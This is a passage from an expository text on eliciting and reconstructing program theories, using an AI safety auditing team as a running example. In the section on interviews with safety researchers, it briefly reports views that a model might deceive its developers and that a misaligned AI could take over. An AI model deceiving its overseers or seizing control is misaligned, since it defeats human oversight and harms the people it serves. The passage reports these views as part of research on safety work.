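Gerlofs would keep both the logical minimum and the general rule, and treat the rule as the reason for believing the minimum. Suppose Tony argues that Max can fly because Max is a bat, and Bob replies that Max has torn wings. Bob can accept that bats fly and still deny that Max can. The distinction is also useful in a program theory, where an evaluator may accept that developers usually act on evidence of danger but doubt that a particular company will do so a week before a rival's launch.

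### Using what else the speaker has said

An analyst can also compare each candidate with the speaker's other statements. Brun and Rott (2013), in *Interpreting Enthymematic Arguments Using Belief Revision*, make this the centre of their method. They don't look for a missing sentence to add to the argument. They build up a picture of the author's beliefs, add the stated premises to it, and check whether the conclusion follows. In their notation, the test is

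B ⊗ P ⊢ c

where B is the set of beliefs and dispositions that the interpreter attributes to the author, P is the stated premises, ⊗ is the operation of adding the premises to those beliefs, and ⊢ means that the conclusion, c, follows. The interpreter starts with beliefs that anyone in the author's situation would probably have, adjusts them to fit what he or she knows about this author, and revises them after each new argument.

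Brun and Rott apply the method to an argument against thinking machines that Alan Turing discussed in 1950. The argument is that thinking requires an immortal soul, and God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, so machines cannot think. This leaves open whether a machine could get a soul some other way. The usual solution is to add a premise such as "Nothing has an immortal soul unless God gave it one", but an analyst could word it in several ways. Brun and Rott see no need to choose one wording if the author's other beliefs support the conclusion.

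The same reasoning applies to the safety team. If the team has written elsewhere that a clean audit doesn't prove a model safe, its members probably don't believe that every dangerous tendency leaves a readable trace. The evaluator can then rule out the strong warrant without knowing exactly how they would word the weak one. If the team's papers don't address the question, both warrants remain possible, and Brun and Rott acknowledge that the method usually doesn't produce a single interpretation.

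Jacquette is more pessimistic about recovering what an author had in mind, because readers often know nothing about the author's beliefs or even who the author was. Evaluators are usually in a better position, since a program's staff have often written other documents and can still answer questions.

### Charity and its cost

The principle of charity is a third guide. *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, by Stevens, defines it as interpreting someone's argument as a stronger one where the wording and background make that plausible, even against one's first impression. The principle is sensible up to a point, because people leave out what seems obvious and it would be unfair to treat every omission as a mistake. Jacquette uses charity to rank the possible repairs. He allows premises of the form "if P, then C" because some arguments need them, but he ranks them below every repair that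 adds something of substance.

Analysts disagree about how much charity to show. Govier, in *A New Approach to Charity*, reports a scale by Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett. At the mild end, an interpreter doesn't assume in advance that people are irrational. A moderate interpreter calls someone irrational only when evidence supports an account of what the person is doing instead of reasoning well. At the strong end, an interpreter requires overwhelming evidence or never calls anyone irrational. Like Thagard and Nisbett, Govier prefers the mild and moderate versions, because strong charity makes an interpreter ignore good evidence that people hold mistaken beliefs. If a community performs a ceremony to bring rain, and everything its members do and say suggests that they expect it to work, an outsider's disbelief is no reason to attribute a different belief to them.

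Charity can therefore hide a speaker's real mistake. Suppose the leader of the safety team believes that every dangerous tendency leaves a readable trace. A charitable evaluator finds this implausible and writes down the weak warrant instead. The reconstruction looks reasonable and gives a funder no reason to worry. Meanwhile the leader, acting on the mistaken belief that the report left out, tells developers that a model with a clean audit needs no further tests.

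The evaluator has made the theory more plausible but less faithful. This is easy to do without noticing, because a clear and logical reconstruction feels accurate. Govier warns against confusing the two. Sometimes the argument has no missing premise. She thinks Hardin's is probably just a fallacy, and adding a premise to repair it would disguise the error. Brun and Rott regard the decision whether to add a premise as a judgment about who is more likely to have made a mistake, the author in presenting the argument as valid or the interpreter in finding it invalid.

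An evaluator can reduce the risk by writing down both warrants and marking them as inferences. The weak warrant shows whether the program has a defensible rationale, and the strong one reminds the evaluator to check whether anyone relies on it. If the evaluator reports only the charitable warrant, readers cannot tell which parts of the theory came from the program's people and which the evaluator added to be fair to them.

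### How far people agree

Because many warrants can fit, two analysts may well choose different ones. Boltužić and Šnajder (2016), in *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, measured how much people differ. They took 500 pairs of claims from online debates about marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. Each paired a user's own words with a standard claim that earlier researchers had matched to them. Three annotators wrote the premises that would lead from one to the other, or declined if they thought the claims didn't match.

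The three annotators wrote an average of 3.6, 2.6 and 2.0 premises for each gap. Each declined between 1.2 and 14.5 percent of the pairs. Their sets of premises had only 32 percent of their words in common. In one example, a user had written that marijuana causes paranoia, and the standard claim was that legalising it causes crime. One annotator connected the two claims with six premises, by way of war and aggression. Another wrote a single premise, that paranoia can lead to crime.

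The 32 percent figure probably exaggerates the disagreement, because two people can express the same belief in different words. Many of the comments were also vague, and *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts* (2019) points out that the annotators were told only to fill the gap. Clearer instructions and discussion may help annotators agree. In a study of short German essays, expert annotators worked in rounds until they agreed on a single proposition. But agreement among analysts doesn't show that they found what the writer believed. Boltužić and Šnajder acknowledge that their study couldn't recover the writers' real premises.

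They also classified 50 of the premises about marijuana and judged that 38 percent were beliefs that only supporters of the claim would accept. The sample is small, but it suggests that people leave out contested beliefs as well as obvious ones. An evaluator who fills gaps only with common knowledge is likely to miss the contested ones.

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, tried to make the search for unstated warrants more systematic by first arguing for the opposite conclusion. One of their examples is the argument that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence. The analyst asks what would make the same reason support legal declawing, and one answer is that most house cats don't face enemies. Reversing this gives a warrant for the original argument, that most house cats do face enemies. The person making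 the argument may never have considered this questionable assumption.

The same trick works on the safety team's sentence. Auditing tools could make releases more dangerous if a clean audit gave developers the confidence to release models they would otherwise have held back. So the team must be assuming this won't happen often enough to cancel the benefits. That assumption doesn't appear in any of the four links, and an evaluator who only checked whether each link was supported might never find it.

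Habernal and colleagues had crowdworkers apply the procedure to 5,000 comments from *New York Times* debates, which yielded 1,970 usable arguments. The procedure doesn't work on every argument, because some reasons contain the speaker's position so completely that nobody can make them support the opposite claim. The results also don't show that people independently arrive at the same warrant, because the workers checked one another's warrants in several rounds, the researchers discarded the ones that failed, and an expert settled the disputed cases.

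### Language models

Habernal and colleagues turned the 1,970 arguments into a test for computers. Given a reason and a claim, a program had to choose between the correct warrant and its opposite. The language models of the time did poorly. In 2019 Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao reported that a newer model, BERT, could reach 77 percent, only three points below the average for untrained people. They then found that it was relying on accidental patterns in the wording, such as the word "not" in the correct answers. When they rebalanced the test so that these patterns no longer helped, the score fell to chance.

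Language models have improved greatly since then, so the result is now useful mainly as a warning about tests. If the wording of a set of missing premises gives the answers away, a high score doesn't show that a model can reason about arguments.

However, better reasoning doesn't reveal which warrant the people in a program hold. A model that sees only the safety team's sentence can suggest the strong and weak warrants and explain what follows from each, but the sentence contains too little information to identify which one the team holds. The evaluator can use the model to produce rival warrants he or she would not have thought of, and then ask the team what a developer should do after a clean audit.

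## Interviews: drawing out what people believe

If an evaluator asks the safety team how its auditing tools will reduce harm, someone will probably recite the sentence from the website, because people who regularly explain their work to funders and job candidates have an answer ready. Leeuw's elicitation method is a set of techniques to draw out the beliefs people rely on when they make decisions, rather than their prepared answers.

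### Mental models

The method draws on research into mental models, or cognitive maps, which are people's internal pictures of how their organisation and its surroundings work. According to the European Commission guide, these pictures include the organisation's strategies and their chances of success, the role of power, and the person's own part in events. They partly determine what people do, and some of their content is tacit. An evaluator can look for them by reading internal documents, watching decisions being made, or working alongside managers when a strategy breaks down. The advantage of interviews is that the evaluator can ask about beliefs that were never written down.

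Pyrko and Dörfler, in *Using Causal Mapping in the Analysis of Semi-structured Interviews*, describe one way to record the answers, as a map of statements linked by arrows. The method goes back to the psychologist George Kelly, who argued in 1955 that people make sense of the world and anticipate events by noticing similarities and contrasts. An interviewer in this tradition therefore asks about the alternative to a goal as well as the goal itself. As an example, one of the researchers mapped his plan to write a conference paper rather than miss the deadline. Arrows into this statement showed how he could do it, by working at weekends and reusing existing research. Arrows out of it showed why he wanted to do it, to attend the conference, meet colleagues and publish more. The arrow from a trip to Portugal had a minus sign, because the trip would probably make him miss the deadline.

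The alternative a person rejects can reveal a lot about their theory. One member of the safety team might want to publish a tool "rather than let one company keep it", and another "rather than spend a year perfecting it". The first seems to believe that the tool will help only if many developers have it, and the second seems to believe that there isn't much time.

Pyrko and Dörfler caution that a map captures only part of someone's thinking, about one problem at one time. They also hold that people can't fully separate thinking from talking, as in the saying "I don't know what I think until I hear what I say." People can therefore form a belief during an interview instead of reporting one they already held, and the evaluator may not be able to tell which happened.

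### Trigger questions

Leeuw's interviews rely on trigger questions, which prompt people to reason aloud instead of repeating the official account. The interviewer keeps the conversation open-ended and a little playful, and avoids formal language, because people find it easier to depart from that account when they talk informally. Asking them to take on an unusual role has a similar effect. The interviewer also listens for inconsistencies and sets interviewees "against themselves", for example by asking how two things they have said can both be true.

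An evaluator might ask a researcher on the safety team questions like these:

| Question | What it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|
| A developer audits a model with your tool and finds nothing. What should it do next? | Whether the researcher believes that every dangerous tendency leaves a readable trace |
| It's five years from now. Every developer uses your tool, and AI is no safer. What went wrong? | The link in the theory that the researcher trusts least |
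| You run an AI company and you don't want this tool anywhere near your models. Why not? | What the researcher believes about developers' incentives |
| What result would make you drop this project? | The belief on which the project depends, or a sign that the researcher has some other reason for doing it |
| You say audits prevent harm, but you spent last year studying a tiny model that nobody will release. How does that help? | An unstated warrant, perhaps that methods for small models will also work on large ones |

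Interview questions need follow-ups. BetterEvaluation's *Articulating mental models*, a guide for evaluators, recommends asking why the person expects one thing to lead to another. The answers can reveal mechanisms, as well as outside conditions that have to hold.

The last question in the table is the riskiest. A researcher who has never thought about the contradiction may invent an explanation on the spot, which the evaluator may mistake for a long-held belief. It is safer to ask first how the researcher chose last year's project, and only then raise the contradiction.

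After the interviews, the evaluator analyses the transcripts, sometimes with software, and reports back to each person and to the team. It makes sense to report to individuals first, so that a junior researcher can correct the record before the boss reads it. The team can then see where its members differ, and a structured debate can explore why. Evaluators may merge the individual maps into one, but Pyrko and Dörfler point out that a shared map no longer represents any one person's thoughts. The evaluator should therefore keep the originals. Finally, the evaluator tests the beliefs for plausibility, as with a theory reconstructed from documents.

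Van Urk and colleagues (2016), in *Involving stakeholders in programme theory*, complain that evaluators seldom report exactly how they got from their sources to the finished theory. This makes it hard to judge whether the theory is valid or to find out which methods work.

### A theory for a university outreach program

Christie and Alkin (2003) give one of the more detailed accounts in *The User-Oriented Evaluator's Role in Formulating a Program Theory*, which describes their evaluation of an outreach program at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In 1996 California passed Proposition 209, which abolished the state's affirmative action policy. Between the autumns of 1997 and 1998, the number of African American and Native American freshmen at UCLA fell by about 43 percent, and the number of Latino freshmen by 33 percent. The university responded with a large outreach program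 in local schools. Another evaluator had already reported on the program, but the people running it found that report virtually useless.

The staff believed that they already had a program theory. UCLA faculty had reviewed the research on school reform and identified six conditions that schools needed if their students were to get into the university:

- a culture in which adults and students expect college
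- an identity as a future student that doesn't mean giving up one's background
- a rigorous curriculum
- good teaching
- support such as tutoring and advice on financial aid
- connections with parents and the community

Christie and Alkin saw that this list described a school where the program had already succeeded, but not how a Saturday class or a workshop for parents would help create such a school. The staff found this hard to grasp because they felt a theory was guiding their work.

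The evaluators began with four group interviews with all 32 field workers, who listed 13 activities they did in the part of the program that worked with selected students and 24 in the part that worked with whole schools. For the student part, the evaluators then asked how much each of the 13 activities affected each of the six conditions, which made 78 possible links.

The evaluators put these questions in a Delphi study, in which people fill in questionnaires privately, learn how the rest of the group answered, and can change their answers. Outreach was politically sensitive, and the evaluators worried that staff in a meeting would follow influential colleagues. Fifteen of the 19 staff returned the first questionnaire. The evaluators counted a majority as consensus, so eight people could settle a link, and 29 links remained unsettled after this round. They asked people who gave extreme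 ratings to explain them, then sent everyone the reasons, without names, along with the average ratings. Fourteen people answered again, after which only two links were still in dispute, both about whether an activity improved teaching.

The result was a chain in which activities create the six conditions and the conditions lead to more admissions. In one activity, Service Learning, high school students taught study skills to younger ones. The staff marked it "not applicable" to all six conditions even though it was a major part of the program, so the evaluators decided to examine it next. But the evaluators had also told staff to say so if they didn't take part in an activity, and some may have marked Service Learning "not applicable" for that reason.

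The staff supplied the activities and the ratings, but Christie and Alkin also shaped the theory. They noticed the missing step, checked the research behind the six conditions, chose the form of the questions and decided what counted as agreement. The staff rated 51 of the 78 links as "great", which suggests that most effects are strong, but the ratings don't explain why. A Saturday class might change students' sense of identity because they meet others like themselves or because they get used to the campus. The evaluators acknowledged that staff perceptions were not the best measure of the program's impact. The staff's rapid move towards consensus is also hard to interpret, because the anonymous reasons may have persuaded them or they may just have moved towards the average.

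Christie and Alkin report that Chen and Rossi advised evaluators to build program theories from social science where possible, because the views of the people involved can be biased. This is sensible if the aim is a plausible theory, but a theory meant to reflect what those people believe should include their biases.

### Rating links or drawing them

The UCLA staff judged links that the evaluators had laid out for them. *Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) compared a similar pairwise method, in which people consider ideas two at a time and judge whether one influences the other, with a freehand method, in which they draw the map themselves. The pairwise method produced more elaborate maps, but participants found it harder, less engaging and less representative of their views.

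The difference in detail is to be expected, because twelve ideas make 66 pairs, and someone who has to consider every pair will probably accept links they would never have drawn. Some of these links may be real beliefs that seemed too obvious to mention, and others may be guesses made only because the question required an answer. The participants' own verdict doesn't settle which method is more faithful, because they may not know all the beliefs that guide them.

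An evaluator can use both by first having the researcher draw a map freehand, then asking about a few missing links that matter to the theory and marking the additions in another colour. If the researcher leaves out any connection between audits and release decisions but readily agrees to one when asked, the evaluator can note this in the report.

### Knowing one's own reasons

A famous challenge to this kind of interviewing is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, they asked passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the position of the stockings as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

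In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then did a seemingly unrelated task, naming examples of products. Some of the word pairs, such as "ocean" and "moon", were meant to prompt particular answers, such as the detergent Tide. On average, these pairs raised the share of people who gave the expected answer from 10 to 20 percent. When asked to explain their choice, people tended to mention something about the product, for example that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

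Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour, so they explain it with whatever cause seems plausible. Outsiders who hear only a description of the situation tend to give the same explanations. A stated reason can still be correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected to the experiments in 1978 because the researchers could see the effect only by comparing groups, while each participant had experienced only one condition. Somebody who names Tide after memorising "ocean" and "moon" cannot know how often other people name it. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the people choosing stockings may have been right to deny that they had chosen a pair for its place on the table. If they looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one as long as it seemed no worse,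 position affected their choice only indirectly.

In their 1980 paper *Verbal Reports as Data*, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can accurately report what they are attending to during a task, or what they remember immediately afterwards. They are less reliable when they have to explain why they did something, generalise about many occasions, or describe a process they never attended to, because they then have to infer the answer.

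"Why does your research matter?" is a poor question by this standard, since the researcher has to give a general explanation long after the event. An evaluator would learn more by asking a researcher to think aloud while choosing between two project proposals. But thinking aloud captures only the thoughts that come up during the choice, which may not include beliefs the researcher takes for granted.

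Nisbett and Wilson's findings also cast less doubt on people's reports of what they believe than on their explanations of why they acted. A researcher who says that developers will act on evidence of danger is reporting a belief about developers, and may report it correctly. If the same researcher says, "That's why I joined this team," they are explaining a past decision, and the real cause may have been an admired supervisor or a well-timed job offer. Interviews are therefore better evidence of an espoused theory than of a theory-in-use.

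### What experts leave out

Experts also forget to mention things they know. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons, all with a reputation as outstanding teachers, teaching a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera). They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards they interviewed each surgeon in detail about the film, a technique known as cognitive task analysis, and used the answers to list the essential steps and decisions. While teaching, the surgeons had explained how to do only 50, 30 and 26 percent of the steps, and had described 43, 25 and 38 percent of the decisions.

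Sullivan and colleagues' explanation is that practice makes a skill automatic, so experts no longer have conscious access to parts of it. However, the researchers had no independent standard for a complete description, and they built their lists from interviews that a single analyst conducted with the same three surgeons.

A later experiment fixed part of this problem. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compares how three experts explained a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the neck to open the airway, with a 46-item list that researchers drew up with the help of three other surgeons. While teaching the procedure, the experts left out an average of 51 percent of the actions and 73 percent of the decisions. In later interviews, they described 20 of the items without prompting and 31 with it. Detailed questions drew out a good deal, but about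 a third of the list was still missing.

The 73 percent figure is a rough estimate because it comes from three people and a list of five decisions. Some of the omissions may also reflect differences between surgeons, since experts can't be expected to describe steps they don't take. Still, the extra material from these interviews seems useful. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* cites a meta-analysis in which instruction based on cognitive task analysis had a large effect on learning (0.87 standard deviations). This would be surprising if the experts had mostly invented the extra material.

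These results apply only partly to a theory of impact. A surgeon may have performed a procedure hundreds of times and seen the result each time, but nobody has practised preventing AI disasters in that way, so a safety researcher's beliefs about the distant effects of the work are unlikely to have become automatic. Choosing problems and abandoning failed experiments are practised skills, however, and they may depend on beliefs that the researcher no longer notices. An interviewer can borrow the method used with surgeons and take the researcher step by step through a real decision, such as the team's rejection of a project.

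Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours analyzing one procedure, so an evaluator would have to reserve this kind of analysis for a few important decisions.

### Interviews with AI safety researchers

FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, published *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024. The project used 17 interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, to collect opinions that existed only in people's heads and lunchtime conversations. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, and what mistakes the AI safety community had made.

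Two other questions were about how the work was supposed to help. The interviewer asked people to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to say what the community had done. This is a good trigger question because someone who starts from success has to describe the steps that led to it. The interviewer also asked which research direction would reduce the risk most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire.

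The answers varied widely. Seven people accepted, at least to some degree, the story that a misaligned AI would take over the world, and two rejected it. Seven wanted regulation, while two said they weren't enthusiastic about it. The most popular research direction was mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer the internals of AI models. Six people favoured it and two opposed it.

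People who agreed about interpretability could hold different theories. Evan Hubinger thought it essential because he believed no other method could fully rule out that a model was deceiving its developers. Neel Nanda put it in the "big if true" category. Ajeya Cotra wanted more work on tests of models' outward behaviour, which she thought could achieve up to 85 percent of what was needed. She thought interpretability might achieve everything but had made too little progress to rely on. If interpretability research stalled, Hubinger's view would imply that safety was in serious trouble, while Cotra's would imply that researchers should put more effort into other tests.

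Richard Ngo declined to give a theory of change for his proposal to build good scientific institutions. "I can make up answers to this, but I mostly try not to," he said. He argued that understanding a problem helps in ways nobody can predict, and that the history of science is full of failed plans and accidental discoveries. That argument is itself a program theory, though a very general one. Ngo could have produced a more specific one if the interviewer had insisted, but it wouldn't have been the belief that guided him. The interviewer often had to push other people for a concrete story of how a catastrophe might happen, so some of their stories may have been improvised.

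*Big Picture AI Safety* reports several weaknesses in its interviews. The questions changed during the project, and people understood them differently. The interviewer chose people partly for variety and seniority, and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential safety organisation, was available, although many interviewees criticised it. All the interviewees took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. The counts are minimums because not every subject came up in every interview, so if six people favoured interpretability, the other 11 did not necessarily oppose it.

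Many of the interviewees are also named, which may have encouraged them to stay close to their existing public positions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, kept their interviewees anonymous and let them review their quotations before publication. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for 40 to 60 minutes each. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth.

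These interviews asked what people expected to happen and which policies they favoured, so they reveal less about why anyone's own research should help. They do show how much depends on how researchers classify the answers. The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep advanced research systems increasingly to themselves. In the detailed results, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave qualified answers. Field and colleagues used the language model Claude to sort the answers for their charts. The two counts may differ because they classify "it depends" answers differently.

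Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. Those who accept an invitation may differ from those who don't. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which examines what AI safety and ethics researchers think of research on human participants, has the same problem. Its volunteers were probably already well disposed towards such research, and the strongest sceptics may be missing. An evaluator who studies a single team can avoid much of this by interviewing everyone, including anyone who sees no value in theories of impact.

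## Groups: surfacing assumptions through structured disagreement

An evaluator who interviews a program's staff one at a time may end up with several theories that contradict one another. In the strategic assessment approach, the evaluator gathers the people who hold these theories and has them argue. Leeuw took the approach from Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff, who also adapted Toulmin's warrants to business strategy. Mason described an early version in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969). He argued that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions behind a plan and suggest better ones, and he tried his technique on the plans of a company called RMK Abrasives.

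*Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a guide from Cambridge University's Institute for Manufacturing, argues that the best way to test an assumption is to oppose it. Colleagues who share a belief have little reason to mention it, but they will probably notice when someone bases a rival plan on the opposite belief.

### From opposing groups to a shared theory

The European Commission guide divides the approach into four stages: group formation, assumption surfacing, dialectical debate and synthesis.

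The evaluator first invites a wide range of people with an interest in the policy, then forms groups whose members think alike. The groups should differ from one another as much as possible. For the town council's breakfast clubs, one group might consist of health officials who care about nutrition, and another of head teachers who want pupils to arrive on time. The Institute for Manufacturing recommends six to eight people per group, chosen partly because they get on well. Grouping like-minded people lets those with a minority view develop it together, whereas a lone dissenter in a mixed meeting might keep quiet.

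Each group then meets separately to work out what its preferred policy assumes. It lists the people on whom success depends by asking who is affected by the policy, has an interest in it, can help or hinder it, or cares about it. For each, it writes down what it must be assuming about them if it expects the policy to succeed. The health officials would think of children and parents first, but the questions should also lead them to the cooks, and to the assumption that somebody will come in at seven to make the porridge.

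In *Break the Vicious Cycle of Groupthink Using Assumptional Analysis*, Kilmann tells groups to list whatever would have to be true to give their conclusion the most support, whether or not it is true. This is a good way to find what a plan depends on, but it can mislead an evaluator who wants to know what people believed. If the health officials had never thought about the cooks before the meeting, the plan requires an assumption about the cooks that nobody held. The evaluator can ask each group to mark the assumptions its members already had in mind.

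When the groups come back together, each makes the best case for its policy and names its key assumptions, while the others may only ask for information. In the open debate that follows, the groups discuss where their assumptions differ and which of the other groups' assumptions trouble them most.

Mitroff and Bonoma (1978), in *Psychological Assumptions, Experimentation, and Real World Problems*, proposed a similar debate for program evaluation, in which both sides interpret the same data. In their example, a state's new community mental health services keep 10 percent of expected patients out of hospital and cost less per patient, but many of the patients relapse and critics complain about the quality of care. Someone who assumes that community services are cheap and effective would expand them, while someone who assumes that they are cheap but ineffective would improve them or shut them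 down. Both sides can accept every figure, so they have to argue about their assumptions. Mitroff and Bonoma suggest that the person who learns most may be a listener who isn't committed to either side, since no argument will move people who are already certain.

In the synthesis, the groups negotiate over their assumptions and change some, hoping to agree on a new strategy. If they can't agree, they record the disagreement and discuss what research might settle it. The Institute for Manufacturing adds that the groups should look for the data and warrants behind each disputed assumption.

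A debate is less likely to expose an assumption that every group shares. Baer, Dirks and Nickerson (2008), in *A Theory of Strategic Problem Formulation*, point out that such debates test solutions and the assumptions behind them, but start from a problem somebody has already defined. The health officials and the head teachers might both believe that children do badly because their mornings go wrong. Neither group would then ask whether the real cause is how the school teaches reading. Inviting people who oppose the clubs altogether would make that question more likely to come up.

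### The importance-certainty chart

Before the debate, each group rates its assumptions by importance and by certainty, meaning how sure the group is that they are true. To judge importance, Kilmann has the group ask whether it could still argue for its conclusion if the assumption were wrong.

The assumptions and scores below are invented examples of what the health officials might produce. Importance runs from 1 to 10, and certainty runs from 1 (no idea) to 10 (sure the assumption is true).

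| Assumption | Importance | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Children concentrate better after eating | 10 | 8 |
| Children who get no breakfast at home will come to the club | 9 | 2 |
| Schools can find staff to start an hour earlier | 8 | 7 |
| Parents who now provide breakfast will go on doing so | 4 | 3 |
| Children prefer hot food to cereal | 2 | 6 |

The group plots these scores on a chart with four quadrants. The Institute for Manufacturing describes important and certain assumptions as the "bedrock" of the policy. Important but uncertain ones may need research, and the group may well drop the rest.

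The group should first examine whether the children who get no breakfast at home will come. If they stay away, the clubs will mostly feed children who have already eaten, and it won't matter how much food helps a hungry child concentrate. The question is also easy to answer, because a school could open a trial club for two weeks and ask the children who came what they had eaten at home.

As a rough check, the evaluator can multiply each assumption's importance score by 10 minus its certainty score. The assumption about who will come gets 9 × 8 = 72. The others get 28 or less, and their order means little because changing one rating by one point could reverse it.

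On Kilmann's version of the certainty scale, a group that is sure an assumption is *false* counts as certain, so an assumption that would undermine the policy could be classed as bedrock. The evaluator should therefore record whether the group leans towards thinking each assumption true or false.

A high certainty rating also shows only that the group is confident. The designers of the Dutch inspection law expected parents to act on inspection reports and might well have rated that belief as bedrock, although the research contradicted it. In the European Commission guide, groups consult research reviews when they rate their assumptions, which should catch some of these mistakes. But people who have just read a review may report what they now think instead of what they thought when they designed the program. An evaluator who wants both can collect ratings before and after the group sees the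 research.

Comparing the two charts can reveal more than reading either one alone. If the head teachers rate the importance of the assumption about concentration as 3, they probably support the clubs for some other reason.

### A workshop on obesity

Evaluators often have to adapt the method to the time and people available. Siebert and Myles (2019) describe a case from Nottingham Trent University in *Eliciting and reconstructing programme theory*. A public health team at a UK regional health office was asking businesses, charities and public bodies to promise changes that would reduce obesity, and it commissioned the evaluators to help shape the initiative as it got under way.

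The evaluators began by interviewing team members and reading the team's marketing strategy and briefing papers. They used these to draw up a logframe, a table that connects a program's activities with its aims. The team said the table misrepresented its theory. The evaluators realised that they had wrongly assumed the team shared a single theory, and that they had supplied much of the logic themselves.

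They then proposed a half-day team workshop. The senior members who had commissioned the evaluation doubted it was necessary, and some seemed to fear that the evaluators and their own colleagues would criticise their plans. Eventually they gave way. The evaluators invited everyone on the team, and the team took part. Siebert and Myles don't say how many people that was, or mention inviting the outside organisations whose promises the initiative depended on.

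The workshop had four activities:

- **Free listing:** Each person wrote down the program's goals, outcomes and expectations, put them in order of importance, and then shared the list.
- **Sphere of influence:** Working in pairs, people placed activities on a diagram of four concentric circles. Those they controlled most went in the centre, and those they couldn't control at all went outside.
- **Beattie's framework:** People sorted activities into health persuasion, legislative action, personal counselling and community development. The framework separates authoritative from negotiated action, and work with individuals from work with groups. A leaflet telling people to eat less sugar is health persuasion, for example, while helping residents start a walking club is community development.
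- **Concept mapping:** People corrected a partly completed map of the program and drew the links between its activities and outcomes.

The circles helped the team see what it could realistically achieve and use as a measure of success. Beattie's framework was the hardest exercise. People struggled to agree on what kind of intervention they were running, and their different theories began to emerge. Some senior members were openly hostile during the workshop, but Siebert and Myles report that those who resisted most at first came to listen to the others. By the end, the group was working together to connect activities to outcomes.

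Siebert and Myles claim that the resulting theory better reflected the team's shared understanding, and that the workshop aligned people's theories by consensus and reduced their anxiety. These are the evaluators' impressions of their own workshop, and they report no later interviews or other independent checks.

The case is also only a partial test of strategic assessment. The evaluators planned the activities around its four stages, but they didn't form opposing groups, have anyone argue for a rival policy, or ask people to rate their assumptions. They had also filled in part of the concept map beforehand with the program's activities, some possible pitfalls, and a goal and the actions needed to reach it, based on a 2007 British government report on obesity. The team could change any of this. Still, people who had rejected one of the evaluators' diagrams ended the day correcting another,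 and a partly completed map makes some links easier to think of than others.

### Experiments on structured debate

Researchers have tested structured disagreement more rigorously in experiments on group decisions. They usually compare three procedures, which Roberto (2001) describes for business students in *Decision-Making Exercises (A), (B), and (C)*. In the consensus method, a group exchanges ideas freely and looks for a solution everyone can accept. In dialectical inquiry, which is closest to strategic assessment, two subgroups develop opposing plans and debate their assumptions and recommendations. In devil's advocacy, one subgroup makes a proposal and the other criticises it.

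David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan published the best-known comparison of dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in 1986. Their groups analysed a business case, judges rated the assumptions and recommendations, and the participants filled in a questionnaire about the experience. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better assumptions and recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to work together again.

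Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, compared the procedures with middle managers. Conflict again led to better decisions and lower acceptance, but dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy did equally well. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, offer an explanation for conflict's advantage over consensus. Groups that used either form of conflict produced better assumptions and recommendations than their average member did alone, while consensus groups did not, so debate seems to help a group use what its members know.

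The finding about satisfaction is less secure. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game in place of the case. They studied 16 groups of four students and eight groups of four managers, each set split equally among the three procedures and a control condition. Participants were more satisfied with the two conflict methods than with consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result. Groups that used dialectical inquiry also invested the most in factories and research. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of long-term planning, but heavy investment does not show that a plan is good. The study is also weak evidence because it had only two groups of managers per condition.

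Reviews of the wider research don't clearly favour dialectical inquiry. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments, as summarised by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. That supports hearing criticism, but it is limited evidence about group debate. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies since Mason's paper. Case and field studies suggested that dialectical inquiry works, whereas devil's advocacy did better in experiments. The results may differ because the field studies usually involved managers with a real stake in the outcome, while the experiments usually involved students. A method may also seem more helpful when nobody has tried an alternative on the same problem.

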